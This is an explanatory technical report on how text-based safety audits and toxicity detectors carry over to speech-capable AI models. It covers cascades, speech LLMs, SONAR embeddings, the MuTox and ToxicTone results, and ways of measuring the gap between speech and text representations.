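# Speech-text modality gaps and the auditing of speech-capable models

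## Speech-capable models and what an audit of them tests

A speech-capable language model is an AI system that takes spoken input, usually alongside text, and responds to it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, a figure that includes dictation. Gemini 4 Live, the voice model in Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, is already in the Gemini app and is coming to Google's search engine. Safety tests for language models, however, began as lists of written prompts.

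Suppose a developer's model has just passed one of these tests. It declined nearly all of several hundred typed requests for things like weapon instructions, and still answered the harmless questions mixed in. Next month the developer will release the same model with a voice mode. On its own, the test result shows only how the model responds to typed words. Whether the result also holds for the voice mode depends on what the model receives when somebody speaks, and this differs a great deal between systems that look identical to the user.

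When OpenAI gave its model GPT-4o a voice in 2024, it adapted existing text tests to audio. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, staff converted the prompts to audio with text-to-speech synthesis (TTS) and, in most cases, scored only the words of the model's replies. They ran most of the tests for the gravest risks, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, on text and images alone. OpenAI cautioned that TTS handles code and equations badly, and that synthetic prompts may lack the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real use.

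Two years later, OpenAI built new voice tests for GPT-Live-1, which it released in July 2026. (A successor, GPT-Live-1.1, already has its own card in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* list.) The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two sets of prompts. One comes from recordings of users who agreed to share them. For the other, staff generated text from written safety policies and converted it to speech. The company warns that strong results on this synthetic set "may not translate to production behavior". For the user recordings, OpenAI says that staff transcribe the audio, generate the model's response and evaluate it. It doesn't specify whether the model received the recordings or the transcripts, which would be two different tests for an auditor.

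### Embeddings and cosine similarity

All of these systems convert words and sounds into lists of numbers called embeddings, or vectors. Training tends to give similar embeddings to inputs that the model should treat alike. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Say that a written sentence gets the vector $t = (3, 4)$ and a recording of the same sentence gets $s = (4, 3)$. The usual score for how alike they are is cosine similarity. Multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

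$$\cos(t,s)=\frac{3\times 4+4\times 3}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}\;\sqrt{4^2+3^2}}=\frac{24}{25}=0.96$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the score, so $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ score 1. The formula needs exactly one vector per input. A recording usually produces many more vectors than its text does, so researchers have to average the vectors first or use a measure built for sets of vectors.

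A shared space is a vector space into which a system maps both speech and text, so that one component can process either. In *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2024) spell out the assumption behind such systems, which is that inputs end up in a space of meanings that does not depend on their original form. Whether 0.96 is close enough depends on the component that processes the vectors.

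### One spoken question, three designs

Someone asks a voice assistant, "Is it safe to take fifteen milligrams of this?" The speaker sounds about ten years old and is crying.

The oldest design is a cascade, in which automatic speech recognition (ASR) transcribes the recording, a text language model writes an answer to the transcript, and a TTS system reads the answer aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade, according to OpenAI. The language model receives nine written words, which don't reveal the speaker's age or tears. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026), lists the neglect of "cues such as tone and pacing" among the faults of cascades.

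For the auditor, though, a cascade is the easy case. The language model does what it did in the text test, which is to read text, so the text results apply, with two deductions. One is for transcription errors. If the recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen", the model answers a different question, perhaps faultlessly. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives an example from a multiple-choice test in which "a mountie" came out as "Amante", and with it went the clue that pointed to Canada. The other deduction is for acoustic cues, meaning the information in a recording beyond its words: emotion, stress, accent, the speaker's apparent age, sounds in the room. (People may also phrase things differently aloud than at a keyboard, so a set of typed prompts can miss what callers ask even when every transcript is perfect.)

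How much the loss of acoustic cues matters depends on the task, and Billa puts that dependence into a formula. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ the transcript and $Y$ the correct label for the task. Then

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Billa calls the difference the acoustic surplus. For sorting news stories by topic it should be close to zero, since the words give the topic away. For spotting sarcasm it should be larger. The question about the dose could fall on either side. If the right answer is the same whoever asks, the transcript is enough. If the developer's policy calls for a different answer to a child, part of what settles the right answer exists only in the sound.

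A speech LLM answers a spoken question without first transcribing it. An audio encoder turns the recording into vectors, a projector converts them into vectors that the language model can process, and the language model generates the answer. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) describes a popular recipe called SLAM. For example, a three-second question recorded at 16,000 samples a second contains 48,000 numbers, which an encoder that outputs 50 vectors a second reduces to 150 vectors. SLAM then joins neighbouring vectors end to end, say five at a time, to make 30 longer ones. The projector converts each of these into the language model's embedding space, where they come before the vectors for any written instruction. In the standard recipe, the developer trains only the projector and leaves the language model frozen.

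The language model in the voice mode may therefore have the same weights as the one that passed the text test and still receive input that no typed prompt contains. Typed text reaches a language model as vectors from a fixed table, which has one vector for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. A projector's output is not limited to that table, so it can land between the entries or far from all of them. The 30 vectors may also carry the child's pitch and crying, if the encoder kept them and the projector passed them on. If the developer retrains the language model along with the projector, the earlier text results no longer describe the model on sale.

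Billa hypothesises that where the acoustic surplus is near zero, a speech LLM should behave just like a cascade built around the same language model, with the same right answers and the same mistakes. If that held for safety behaviour, an auditor could learn most of what they need by testing the cascade. But the formula concerns the information a transcript contains, and a particular speech LLM may fail to extract the words from the audio, or may extract them but handle them differently from typed words.

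The remaining design, a fixed-size sentence encoder, turns a whole typed or spoken utterance into a single vector rather than answering questions. Another component, such as a classifier that flags toxic speech, then acts on that vector. SONAR, one of the systems that Lee and colleagues studied, has one text encoder for many languages and a separate speech encoder for each language. Its developers trained it explicitly to align the vectors of equivalent sentences across languages and across speech and text. SONAR pools the sequence of vectors for an utterance, combining them into one vector of fixed size. For the child's question, the classifier receives only this vector, which is the same length as the vector for a single word or a minute of talk. It receives no transcript or audio. A text result for this classifier carries over to speech whenever the spoken vector falls on the same side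 of the decision boundary as the written one.

Real products mix the designs. In GPT-Live, as Uberti and Malkani describe it, audio streams straight into the voice model, which can pass harder work to a second model such as GPT-5.5. A server also uses partial transcripts and timing signals to divide the conversation into turns, because parts of OpenAI's safety and analytics infrastructure still work on turns. Developers who build on the model can pair it with models and tools for deeper reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. OpenAI expects delegated work to reflect the safety training of the model that does it. Text results for the second model are therefore evidence about the delegated answers, but hardly any evidence about what the voice model says on its own. GPT-4o had a similar split in 2024, when the model took in audio but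 a moderation filter worked from a transcription of it. If someone said harmless words in a threatening tone, the filter would receive only the words. An auditor who reports that "the system" passed therefore needs to state which component was tested and what input it received.

### What an audit counts

An audit is a planned check of a system against a stated standard, with evidence that others could examine. For a model's voice mode, the standard might be that it declines dangerous requests as reliably as the text mode does. A text-only evaluation is narrower because testers supply prompts as text and score the replies without using any audio.

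The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. Developers want it to be high on harmful prompts. Declining a harmless prompt is a fault called over-refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers with the harmful content. OpenAI scored GPT-4o on two metrics closely related to the over-refusal and harmful-answer rates, "not over-refuse" and "not unsafe", for which higher scores are better.

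A model's refusal rate and harmful-answer rate need not add up to 100 percent. Out of 200 harmful prompts, a model might decline 170, give a harmful answer to 10, and give a useless reply to the other 20. Useless replies are a particular concern with speech, because a model that cannot make out a recording may well reply with something irrelevant. This lowers its harmful-answer rate without making it any safer, since the harmful answers would return if the audio were clearer.

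Auditors therefore also want to know whether the words got through. The standard measure is the word error rate (WER), which compares a transcript with what the speaker said:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$ counts the words the recogniser replaced, $D$ the words it dropped, $I$ the words it added, and $N$ the words in the original. Replacing "fifteen" with "fifty" in the nine-word question gives a WER of 1/9, or about 11 percent. Replacing "this" with "these" gives the same score, though only the first mistake could hurt the child. A low WER is therefore little assurance of safety when errors in just a few words could cause harm. WER is also hard to apply to a speech LLM, because the model answers without first writing a transcript. An auditor can ask for one, but that transcript may not match what the model used when it answered.

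To compare speech with text directly, testers use matched pairs, giving a model each prompt once as text and once as speech with the same words. Total scores can hide differences between the two. A model that refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts in each form has the same refusal rate, but if the ten it fails to refuse are different prompts each time, it behaved differently on twenty of them. Billa makes the same point about accuracy and compares systems example by example. He also pairs each open-weight speech LLM with a cascade that runs the same language model. Otherwise, a comparison between Qwen2-Audio, which contains the language model Qwen2-7B, and a cascade built around the newer Qwen2.5-7B would mix differences in how the systems take in sound with differences in how they reason.

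### Two gaps with one name

In this report, the representation gap is the difference between a model's internal vectors for the same words spoken and written. The behaviour gap is the difference in accuracy, refusals or harmful answers when the same words arrive as speech instead of text. Researchers call both the "modality gap". Lee and colleagues use the phrase for the difference between representations, while others use it for a drop in performance. Cuervo and colleagues, whose work Billa discusses, use "text understanding gap" for the drop in performance from the original text model, given text, to the speech LLM built from it, given speech. That comparison changes the input and, if the developer retrained the language model, the model as well.

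Either gap can occur without the other, as the two-number vectors show. If the written request is at $(3,4)$ and the spoken one is at $(4,3)$, their cosine similarity is 0.96, but a model that refuses whenever the second number is larger than the first will refuse the written request and answer the spoken one. If the spoken request is instead at $(4,-3)$, at right angles to the written one, the cosine similarity is 0, but a model that refuses whenever the first number is positive will refuse both. Real networks apply far more complicated rules to far longer vectors, so these examples don't show how often either case occurs in practice, but they do show that one gap can't be inferred from the other without a test.

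Two questions remain. The first is whether a shared space represents the same words equivalently in speech and text, so that any component using the vectors treats both forms alike. The second is whether text tests can replace speech tests of the same system. A yes to the first would partly support a yes to the second, but only for the words themselves. However closely the speech and text vectors match, a typed prompt lacks features of the voice, such as whether the speaker sounds like a child.

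## Sentence embeddings shared by speech and text, and toxicity detectors built on them

The case for testing only in text is strongest for fixed-size sentence encoders, which developers train to give a recording and its transcript the same vector. If the training worked perfectly, a toxicity detector built on those vectors would give a sentence the same score whether it was spoken or typed, and testing on audio would add nothing to testing on text. Meta released one such encoder, SONAR, in 2023 and a successor, Omnilingual SONAR, in 2026. Researchers have built toxicity detectors on the original SONAR and tested them on recordings.

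### Text first, then speech

In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) began with text alone. They started from a translation model for 200 languages, in which an encoder produces one vector for each word fragment of a sentence and a decoder writes the translation from those vectors. They averaged the encoder's vectors into one and gave the decoder only that vector. For the model to translate well, the encoder therefore has to fit the content of the whole sentence into a single vector.

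A model can translate well even when the vectors of a sentence and its translation are far apart, because a capable decoder can learn to write the same English sentence from both. Training therefore included a penalty on the squared distance between the two vectors. By itself, this penalty could be minimized by giving every sentence the same vector, which would be useless. The translation task and a small extra task of restoring corrupted sentences work against that, since the decoder can't write different sentences from identical vectors.

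The resulting vectors preserve content better than wording. In one example, Duquenne and colleagues encode a long English sentence about a professor of medicine and decode it back into English. The output keeps every name and institution but changes "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages".

Only then did they add speech. They froze the text encoder and used it as a teacher. For each training recording, the text encoder turned the transcript into a vector $x$, and a new speech encoder turned the audio into a vector $s$. Training adjusted the speech encoder to make the squared distance between the two as small as possible:

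$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert s-x\rVert^2$$

If the transcript is at $(3,4)$ and the recording at $(4,3)$, the loss is $1^2+1^2=2$. The loss is stricter than cosine similarity, since a recording at $(6,8)$ has a cosine similarity of 1 with the transcript but a loss of 25.

Before it can compute this loss, the speech encoder has to pool the many vectors of a recording into one. Plain averaging gives a pause as much weight as a word. Attention pooling instead uses a small network, three layers deep in SONAR, to work out how much each slice of the recording should count. In its simplest form,

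$$s=\sum_i w_i h_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for slice $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. To choose between methods, Duquenne and colleagues decoded French speech vectors into English and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaging scored 25.2, taking the maximum of each coordinate scored 31.6, and attention pooling scored 33.3. They went on to train speech encoders for 37 languages.

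*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) kept this order and the same speech loss on a much larger scale. Its text encoder covers more than 4,200 language varieties. A single speech encoder, trained on about 121,000 hours of transcribed recordings, covers 177 spoken languages.

The main change is in the text stage. The team had a language model write near-misses for English sentences, such as "It was not carrying a special mission unit" for the same sentence without "not". They then trained the text encoder to keep a sentence closer to its true translation than to the near-misses. For a sentence $x$ with translation $y$ and near-misses $h$, this part of the loss is

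$$-\log\frac{e^{\phi(x,y)}}{e^{\phi(x,y)}+\sum_h e^{\phi(x,h)}}$$

where $\phi$ is 100 times the cosine similarity. Take a single near-miss. If the translation has a cosine of 0.95 with the sentence and the near-miss has 0.93, the loss is about 0.13. If both have 0.95, it rises to 0.69. A difference of two hundredths in cosine therefore matters a lot, and the text encoder learns to register a single "not". The speech stage has no such term. It pulls each recording toward its transcript, and nothing in it pushes two deliveries of the same sentence apart.

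### Two readings of "I'm fine"

If someone says "I'm fine" twice, once brightly and once through tears, the two recordings have the same transcript. The frozen text encoder computes the target from the transcript alone, so the target is the same for both.

The consequence follows from the loss. Suppose $n$ recordings share the transcript vector $x$, and call their own vectors $s_1,\dots,s_n$, with average $\bar s$. The mean loss then splits into two parts:

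$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert s_i-x\rVert^2=\lVert \bar s-x\rVert^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert s_i-\bar s\rVert^2$$

The last term is the spread among the readings. If the target is $(3,4)$, the bright reading is at $(3,5)$ and the tearful one is at $(3,3)$, their average equals the target, but the loss is still 1, all of it from the difference in tone. The encoder can remove this loss only by mapping both readings to $(3,4)$, where no later component can tell them apart. In this sense the loss rewards discarding acoustic cues.

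Training rewards the encoder for ignoring vocal cues but doesn't guarantee that it will. Trained encoders never reach zero loss, and the remaining error may vary with the voice. A cue can also survive if the transcript records it. For example, if the transcriber writes "I'm fine?" to mark a rising tone, the target embedding changes too. When tone and vocabulary are correlated, as when angry people choose angry words, the encoder may also use tone as evidence of which words were spoken.

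Squared error also favours averaging the possible meanings of an unclear recording. If the speaker is equally likely to have said "fifteen" or "fifty", the output with the lowest expected loss is the midpoint between the two target embeddings, which may not be the embedding of any sentence. A speech recogniser has to write one word or the other. A half-heard insult could similarly be embedded between an insult and something harmless, and it is hard to predict which side of a toxicity classifier's boundary that point would fall on.

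*Aligning Speech Segments Beyond Pure Semantics* (Heffernan, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests the "I'm fine" case almost directly. Its benchmark contains scripted sentences that speakers recorded in several styles, such as happy, sad and confused, in English and five other languages. The task was to match each recording with a recording of its translation in the same style. Matching by SONAR vectors alone got about 84 percent of the pairs wrong, which is about how often someone would be wrong if they recognised every sentence but guessed among six styles. Adding a score for how similar two recordings are in delivery reduced the error to about 56 percent.

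They also tried w2v-BERT, the kind of pretrained speech model from which SONAR's speech encoders start. Vectors from one of its upper-middle layers cut the error almost as far, to 57 percent for matches into English. The starting model therefore holds plenty of information about delivery. (Its last two layers didn't help at all, so some of the loss may come before any training on transcripts.)

Meta built a variant of SONAR that keeps the delivery in a separate vector. In *SONAR EXPRESSIVE*, Duquenne, Heffernan and colleagues (2023) paired the usual embedding, which they describe as capturing only meaning, with another for the expressive properties of the speech. According to *Seamless* (2023), Meta's report on expressive translation, the SONAR encoder stays frozen during training while a new encoder learns to supply whatever else is needed to rebuild the original speech from the two vectors.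 Adding the second vector brought the error in the style-matching test down to about 66 percent, so it carries some of the delivery. A classifier that receives only the ordinary SONAR vector gets none of that benefit, so an auditor of a product described as "built on SONAR" needs to know which vectors it uses.

### What the search and translation scores measure

Two headline figures for Omnilingual SONAR's speech encoder are a 43 percent lower error in cross-lingual and cross-modal search, and 97 percent of the speech translation performance of SeamlessM4T, a Meta translation model. Both come from FLEURS, a collection of recorded sentences with known English translations, but they are for different versions of the encoder, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

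The search test finds the English sentence in a pool whose vector is nearest to that of a foreign-language recording, and counts an error if that sentence isn't the true translation. The ordinary form of the test is too easy to be informative, because on the 36 languages both systems cover, the old SONAR gets only 0.1 percent wrong and the 3-billion-parameter version of its successor 0.4 percent. The harder form adds altered English sentences to the pool, for example with a changed number or name. On this form, SONAR gets 17.7 percent wrong and the 3-billion-parameter successor 10.1 percent, which is the 43 percent reduction. The larger 7-billion-parameter version gets 11.6 percent wrong.

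To translate speech, Janeiro and colleagues fed speech vectors to a decoder trained only on text vectors. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 21.4 BLEU over 101 languages, against 22.0 for SeamlessM4T. On the 73 languages that all the compared systems cover, it scored 24.4 against 25.6, or 95 percent of SeamlessM4T's score. The system saw no translated recordings in training. The decoder would have produced nonsense if the speech vectors had been very different from the text vectors it was trained on.

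The shared space therefore captures most of a spoken sentence's meaning, but a detector needs more than that, and three questions remain open.

Search depends only on which candidate is nearest. A recording and its written counterpart can have a cosine of 0.96 and still fall on opposite sides of a classifier's boundary, as in the example with two-number vectors. That pair would still count as a successful search if no other English sentence were closer.

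Duquenne and colleagues caution that translation has a different weakness, which is that the decoder may restore missing information from its own knowledge of language. If the vector for a recording is slightly off, a fluent decoder can still write the likely sentence, but a small classifier has no such knowledge to correct the error. Neither test penalizes a vector for losing the speaker's tone, because the English reference contains only words.

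Speech also does worse than text within the same embedding space. In the harder search test, the 2023 system got 4.8 percent of written French sentences wrong and 12.3 percent of spoken ones. For Russian, the error rates were 6.5 and 24.6 percent. The written and spoken tests used related but different sets of sentences, so these differences only roughly show how much accuracy drops when the input is speech.

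Spectrum, a language model that Janeiro and colleagues built on the new embeddings, provides a better comparison. It receives a document as a series of sentence vectors. One network processes the series, and a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 generates the answer from the result. The team trained Spectrum on English text only, then gave it the same material in many languages, once as text and once as speech.

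| Task | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with speech |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about a passage | 63.64% | 62.74% |
| Sorting sentences by topic | 85.11% | 82.59% |

The test measured behaviour gaps of 0.9 and 2.5 percentage points, which are small for a model whose own training included no speech. This is the paper's strongest evidence that text results can carry over to speech, but it has two limits for an audit. The tasks can be answered from the words alone, so losing the tone of voice doesn't affect the answers. Also, only the passage was given as speech. The question and answer choices were typed English, so the test provides little evidence of what Spectrum would do with a spoken instruction, especially a harmful one.

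### MuTox, a toxicity detector on SONAR embeddings

Toxicity detection is a harder test of the vectors, since a single slur or a hostile tone can change the label. For *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) collected 20,000 short clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Annotators listened to every clip and decided whether it was toxic. They could attribute toxicity to particular words or to the clip's effect on a listener, for example through a raised voice, an aggressive tone or a veiled threat. They labeled 16 percent of the English clips and 19 percent of the Spanish ones toxic.

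SONAR turns a clip into 1,024 numbers, and a small detector, made of three simple network layers with about 600,000 parameters, turns those into a toxicity score. Because SONAR's text encoder produces the same kind of vector, the detector can also score a transcript. Costa-jussà and colleagues scored the same clips from both the audio and transcripts made by OpenAI's Whisper. Apart from Whisper's mistakes, the words are the same in both cases, so the comparison shows how well a speech vector substitutes for a text vector.

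The table gives each route's AUC and recall on held-out test clips. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Recall is the share of toxic clips that the detector flags when its threshold is set so that a fixed share of its flags are correct.

| Language | AUC, speech | AUC, transcript | Recall, speech | Recall, transcript |
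|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Spanish | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Mandarin | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Dutch | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Average of 30 languages | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The average AUCs for speech and text are almost equal, but individual languages show large differences in both directions. Of the 486 toxic clips in the English test set, the detector finds about 326 from transcripts and about 112 from speech at the same precision. An auditor who tested it on English text and assumed the result held for recordings would have overestimated its recall nearly threefold. In Dutch, the same assumption would have led to an underestimate.

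The speech and transcript routes even rank clips differently. Their scores have a correlation of 0.79, which is high for two different detectors but well below the 1.0 that interchangeable vectors would give.

It isn't clear why English and Spanish speech do so badly. The researchers suggest that transcription quality varies between languages, which might explain why transcripts do worse in some of them. It doesn't explain why speech does worse in English, which Whisper transcribes well. The midpoint effect of squared error could contribute if the speech encoder places indistinct swear words between a toxic and a harmless reading, but nobody has tested this. The choice of clips probably also contributes, because transcripts have an advantage when the toxicity is in the words. Costa-jussà and colleagues selected likely toxic clips by running text classifiers on transcripts or parallel text,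 and they acknowledge that this may bias the dataset toward that kind of toxicity.

MuTox on speech scores lower than the established alternative, a speech recogniser followed by the text classifier Detoxify. The scores are 0.63 against 0.71 in English, and 0.72 against 0.76 on average over the seven languages that Detoxify covers. Given transcripts instead, MuTox averages 0.77 on the same seven languages, so the shortfall seems to come from the speech vectors and not the classifier. MuTox also covers many more languages than Detoxify, which is its main strength.

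The MuTox paper's title calls it a "zero-shot detector" because it can be applied to languages it wasn't trained on. The researchers trained one version on English and Spanish data and tested it on the other 28 languages, where it averaged an AUC of 0.77 on speech. The English and Spanish training data included about 37,000 recordings and some 22,000 written Wikipedia comments, so this result doesn't show transfer from text to speech. Testing that would require training the layers on written sentences alone and then scoring recordings, as Janeiro and colleagues did with Spectrum for topics and reading comprehension. The MuTox paper reports no such experiment for toxicity.

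### ToxicTone and hostility in the voice

If the transcript target strips out tone, the effect should be clearest on clips that are toxic because of their tone. *ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assembled 52,062 Mandarin clips with such clips in mind. Four annotators labelled each clip, with a fifth to break ties, and judged 16,727 of them toxic. They also recorded whether the toxicity came from specific words or from an angry, dismissive, sarcastic or threatening tone.

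The team then trained the same small three-layer classifier on vectors from four encoders. They used SONAR's speech encoder on the audio and its text encoder on automatic transcripts. They also tried Emotion2Vec+, which specialises in vocal emotion, and XLS-R, a general speech model trained on audio without transcripts. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

| Vectors given to the classifier | F1 (%) | Recall (%) |
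|---|---|---|
| SONAR speech | 54.0 | 50.3 |
| SONAR text, from transcripts | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| Emotion2Vec+ | 48.0 | 41.1 |
| XLS-R | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| SONAR speech and Emotion2Vec+ | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| SONAR text and Emotion2Vec+ | 62.5 | 70.1 |
| XLS-R, SONAR speech and Emotion2Vec+ | 61.9 | 61.3 |
| XLS-R, SONAR text and Emotion2Vec+ | 64.2 | 63.5 |

On a dataset with labels for tone, the toxicity classifier scores 3.5 points lower with SONAR's speech vectors than with transcripts, even though the speech encoder has access to the voice. Any information about tone that the speech vectors keep doesn't make up for the words they lose. Of the 1,672 toxic clips in the test set, the classifier detects about 840 from the speech vectors and 988 from the transcripts.

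XLS-R beats both SONAR encoders without using a transcript. Luo and colleagues combined vectors from all its layers, and the style-matching test showed that the middle layers of a similar model carry a lot of information about delivery. This fits the argument about transcript targets but doesn't prove it, since XLS-R also differs from SONAR in size and training data. Emotion2Vec+ vectors raise the transcript score by 5 points but the SONAR speech score by only 2.6. The speech vector may already have held a little of the emotion, or it may have held too little of the wording for the emotion to modify.

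The team also ran the published MuTox detector on these clips without retraining it. It scored an F1 of 29.4 and found 22 percent of the toxic clips. The 54.0 in the table comes from the same speech encoder with the same kind of classifier on top, retrained on ToxicTone's labels. MuTox therefore scored low mostly because of its training data and threshold rather than its encoder.

ToxicTone may contain little speech with a hostile tone. Luo and colleagues started from 770,000 clips and kept almost only those whose transcripts a text classifier had scored as probably toxic. A threat in polite words, for which a transcript is least useful, therefore had little chance of getting into the dataset. Nearly 8,000 clips are labelled for specific words, against about 560 for a threatening tone. The selection method would explain why SONAR's text encoder was the best single input on those threatening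 clips, even though the category is defined by tone.

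## How the distance between speech and text representations is measured

MuTox's scores suggest that SONAR's speech and text vectors differ, but don't show how. For example, the speech vectors may all be shifted from the text vectors by the same amount in the same direction, which is easy to correct, or each recording's vector may be shifted in a different direction, which is much harder to correct. Researchers measure the representation gap with several scores, but none detects every kind of difference.

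### The cone effect in image-text models

The idea of a modality gap comes from work on images. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for pictures and another for captions. CLIP matches pictures to captions well, but its picture vectors all lay in one region of the shared space and its caption vectors in another. Models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences showed the same separation.

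As a measure of the gap, they took the difference between the average picture vector and the average caption vector:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so two of its vectors can be at most 2 apart. The gap between the averages was 0.82.

Part of the explanation is the cone effect, in which a deep network's outputs fill only a narrow cone of the available space. Liang and colleagues took 5,000 outputs from each of three trained encoders and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. The averages were 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51, whereas vectors spread evenly in all directions would average near 0. Even the least similar pairs scored above 0. The cone appears even without training. An image network with random weights averaged 0.99, and the effect persisted when the input was random noise. It seems to come from the nonlinear steps between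 layers, since small random networks without those steps showed little of it.

The random starting weights determine where the cone points. When the team initialised one network 25 times and fed it the same data each time, they got 25 separate cones. A model with two encoders therefore has a gap before training, even if both encoders process the same kind of input.

### A constant offset between speech and text

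Two sentences are enough to show what such a gap does. Let their written forms have the vectors $t_1=(1,0,0)$ and $t_2=(0,1,0)$, and let the spoken forms have the same vectors plus $(0,0,2)$:

$$s_1=(1,0,2),\qquad s_2=(0,1,2)$$

Searching for a recording by its text works perfectly here. Written sentence 1 has a cosine of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.447$ with its own recording and 0 with the other. But the two recordings have a cosine of $4/5=0.8$ with each other, so spoken sentence 1 is closer to the other recording than to its own text.

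Suppose sentence 1 is harmful and a developer trains a detector on text alone. The detector takes the first number in the vector, adds some multiple of the third, and flags anything above 0.5. Every text vector has a 0 in third place, so training on text doesn't determine the multiple, and the detector would pass a text test without error whatever its value. If the multiple is 0.3, every speech score rises by 0.6 and the detector flags both recordings. If it is −0.3, every speech score falls by 0.6 and the detector flags neither.

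A constant offset between speech and text vectors shifts all of a linear detector's speech scores by the same amount. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it wouldn't change. MuTox's AUC on English clips was lower for speech than for transcripts. This suggests that its speech vectors differed from its text vectors by more than a constant offset, but doesn't prove it, because MuTox isn't linear.

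CLIP's training can leave the gap open even though it rewards similar vectors for a picture and its caption. For each picture in a batch, the loss has the same form as the near-miss loss for Omnilingual SONAR's text encoder, with the captions of the other pictures as the near-misses. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because it compares the right caption with the wrong ones. It divides each cosine by a number called the temperature, which ended up at 1/100 in CLIP. At that temperature, the toy example's cosines of 0.447 and 0 become 44.7 and 0, and the loss is practically zero, so closing the gap would barely reduce it. At a temperature of 1, the loss would be 0.49, and closing the gap would reduce it to 0.31.

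CLIP showed the same dependence on temperature. When Liang and colleagues trained it further at temperatures of 1/10 and 1, the gap shrank greatly or closed. At CLIP's own temperature, manually moving the image and text vectors together raised the loss. In a simulation, narrowing the gap raised the loss only when some pictures lay closer to another picture's caption than to their own. The team also trained two models from scratch. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in one, and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the other, where they had reduced the starting gap.

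Researchers still disagree about the cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap remains in an idealised setting without separate cones or the other commonly proposed causes, and proposes the name "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several rival explanations, including insufficient training and datasets in which one modality contains more information than the other. The last explanation would apply to speech, because a recording contains more information than its transcript.

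A speech system may use a different loss. SONAR's speech encoder is trained with a squared-distance loss, which would be 4 for each of the toy recordings, so it directly penalizes an offset. Speech LLMs are usually trained to produce the right output text, with no loss term for the distance between speech and text vectors, so an offset can persist as long as the language model still produces that text.

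### Subtracting the means

If the gap is a constant offset, mean-centering removes it by subtracting each group's average from the vectors in that group. In the toy example, the text vectors average $(0.5,0.5,0)$ and the speech vectors average $(0.5,0.5,2)$. After centering, sentence 1 has the vector $(0.5,-0.5,0)$ and sentence 2 has the vector $(-0.5,0.5,0)$, whether spoken or written. A detector that works on centered vectors would then give the spoken and written forms of a sentence the same score.

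The two averages have to come from comparable samples. Subtracting a speech average computed from sentence 1 alone would turn $s_1$ into $(0,0,0)$ and erase the sentence. Similarly, if an auditor's recordings were mostly harmful requests and the texts mostly harmless ones, centering would remove some of the harmfulness along with the offset.

In *TextME*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested centering by training small networks only on centered text vectors, then giving them centered vectors of images, video, sounds, 3D shapes, X-rays and molecules. An auditor who relies on text tests similarly assumes that a component checked on text will work on other kinds of input. Five thousand samples were enough to estimate each average, and the samples didn't need to be matched pairs. On average across all tasks, the system kept 74.5 percent of the original encoders' scores. For sounds, it kept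 91 percent of the accuracy at sorting everyday noises into categories, but only 68 and 46 percent on two tests of finding the right clip for a caption, so broad categories carried over much better than fine distinctions. None of the tests covered speech paired with its transcript, and some of the loss may come from the new networks rather than the gap.

Moving speech vectors toward text vectors inside a speech LLM can reduce its accuracy. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted speech vectors so that their averages and spreads matched those of text. Accuracy on spoken reasoning questions fell from 62.3 to 46.8 percent when they did this at the input layer, and to 61.2 percent at the last layer. Presumably the model had learned to process speech vectors in their original positions. An offset between speech and text can cause problems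 for a component that has only ever received text, but a component trained on both may need it.

### What centering leaves behind

Suppose the third number in the toy example depends on the voice, and is 2.5 for a loud reading of sentence 1 and 1.5 for a quiet reading of sentence 2. The speech average is the same as before, but subtracting it now leaves 0.5 in the loud reading's vector and −0.5 in the quiet one's. The detector with a multiple of 0.3 would score the loud reading 0.15 too high and the quiet one 0.15 too low, and no single shift could correct both.

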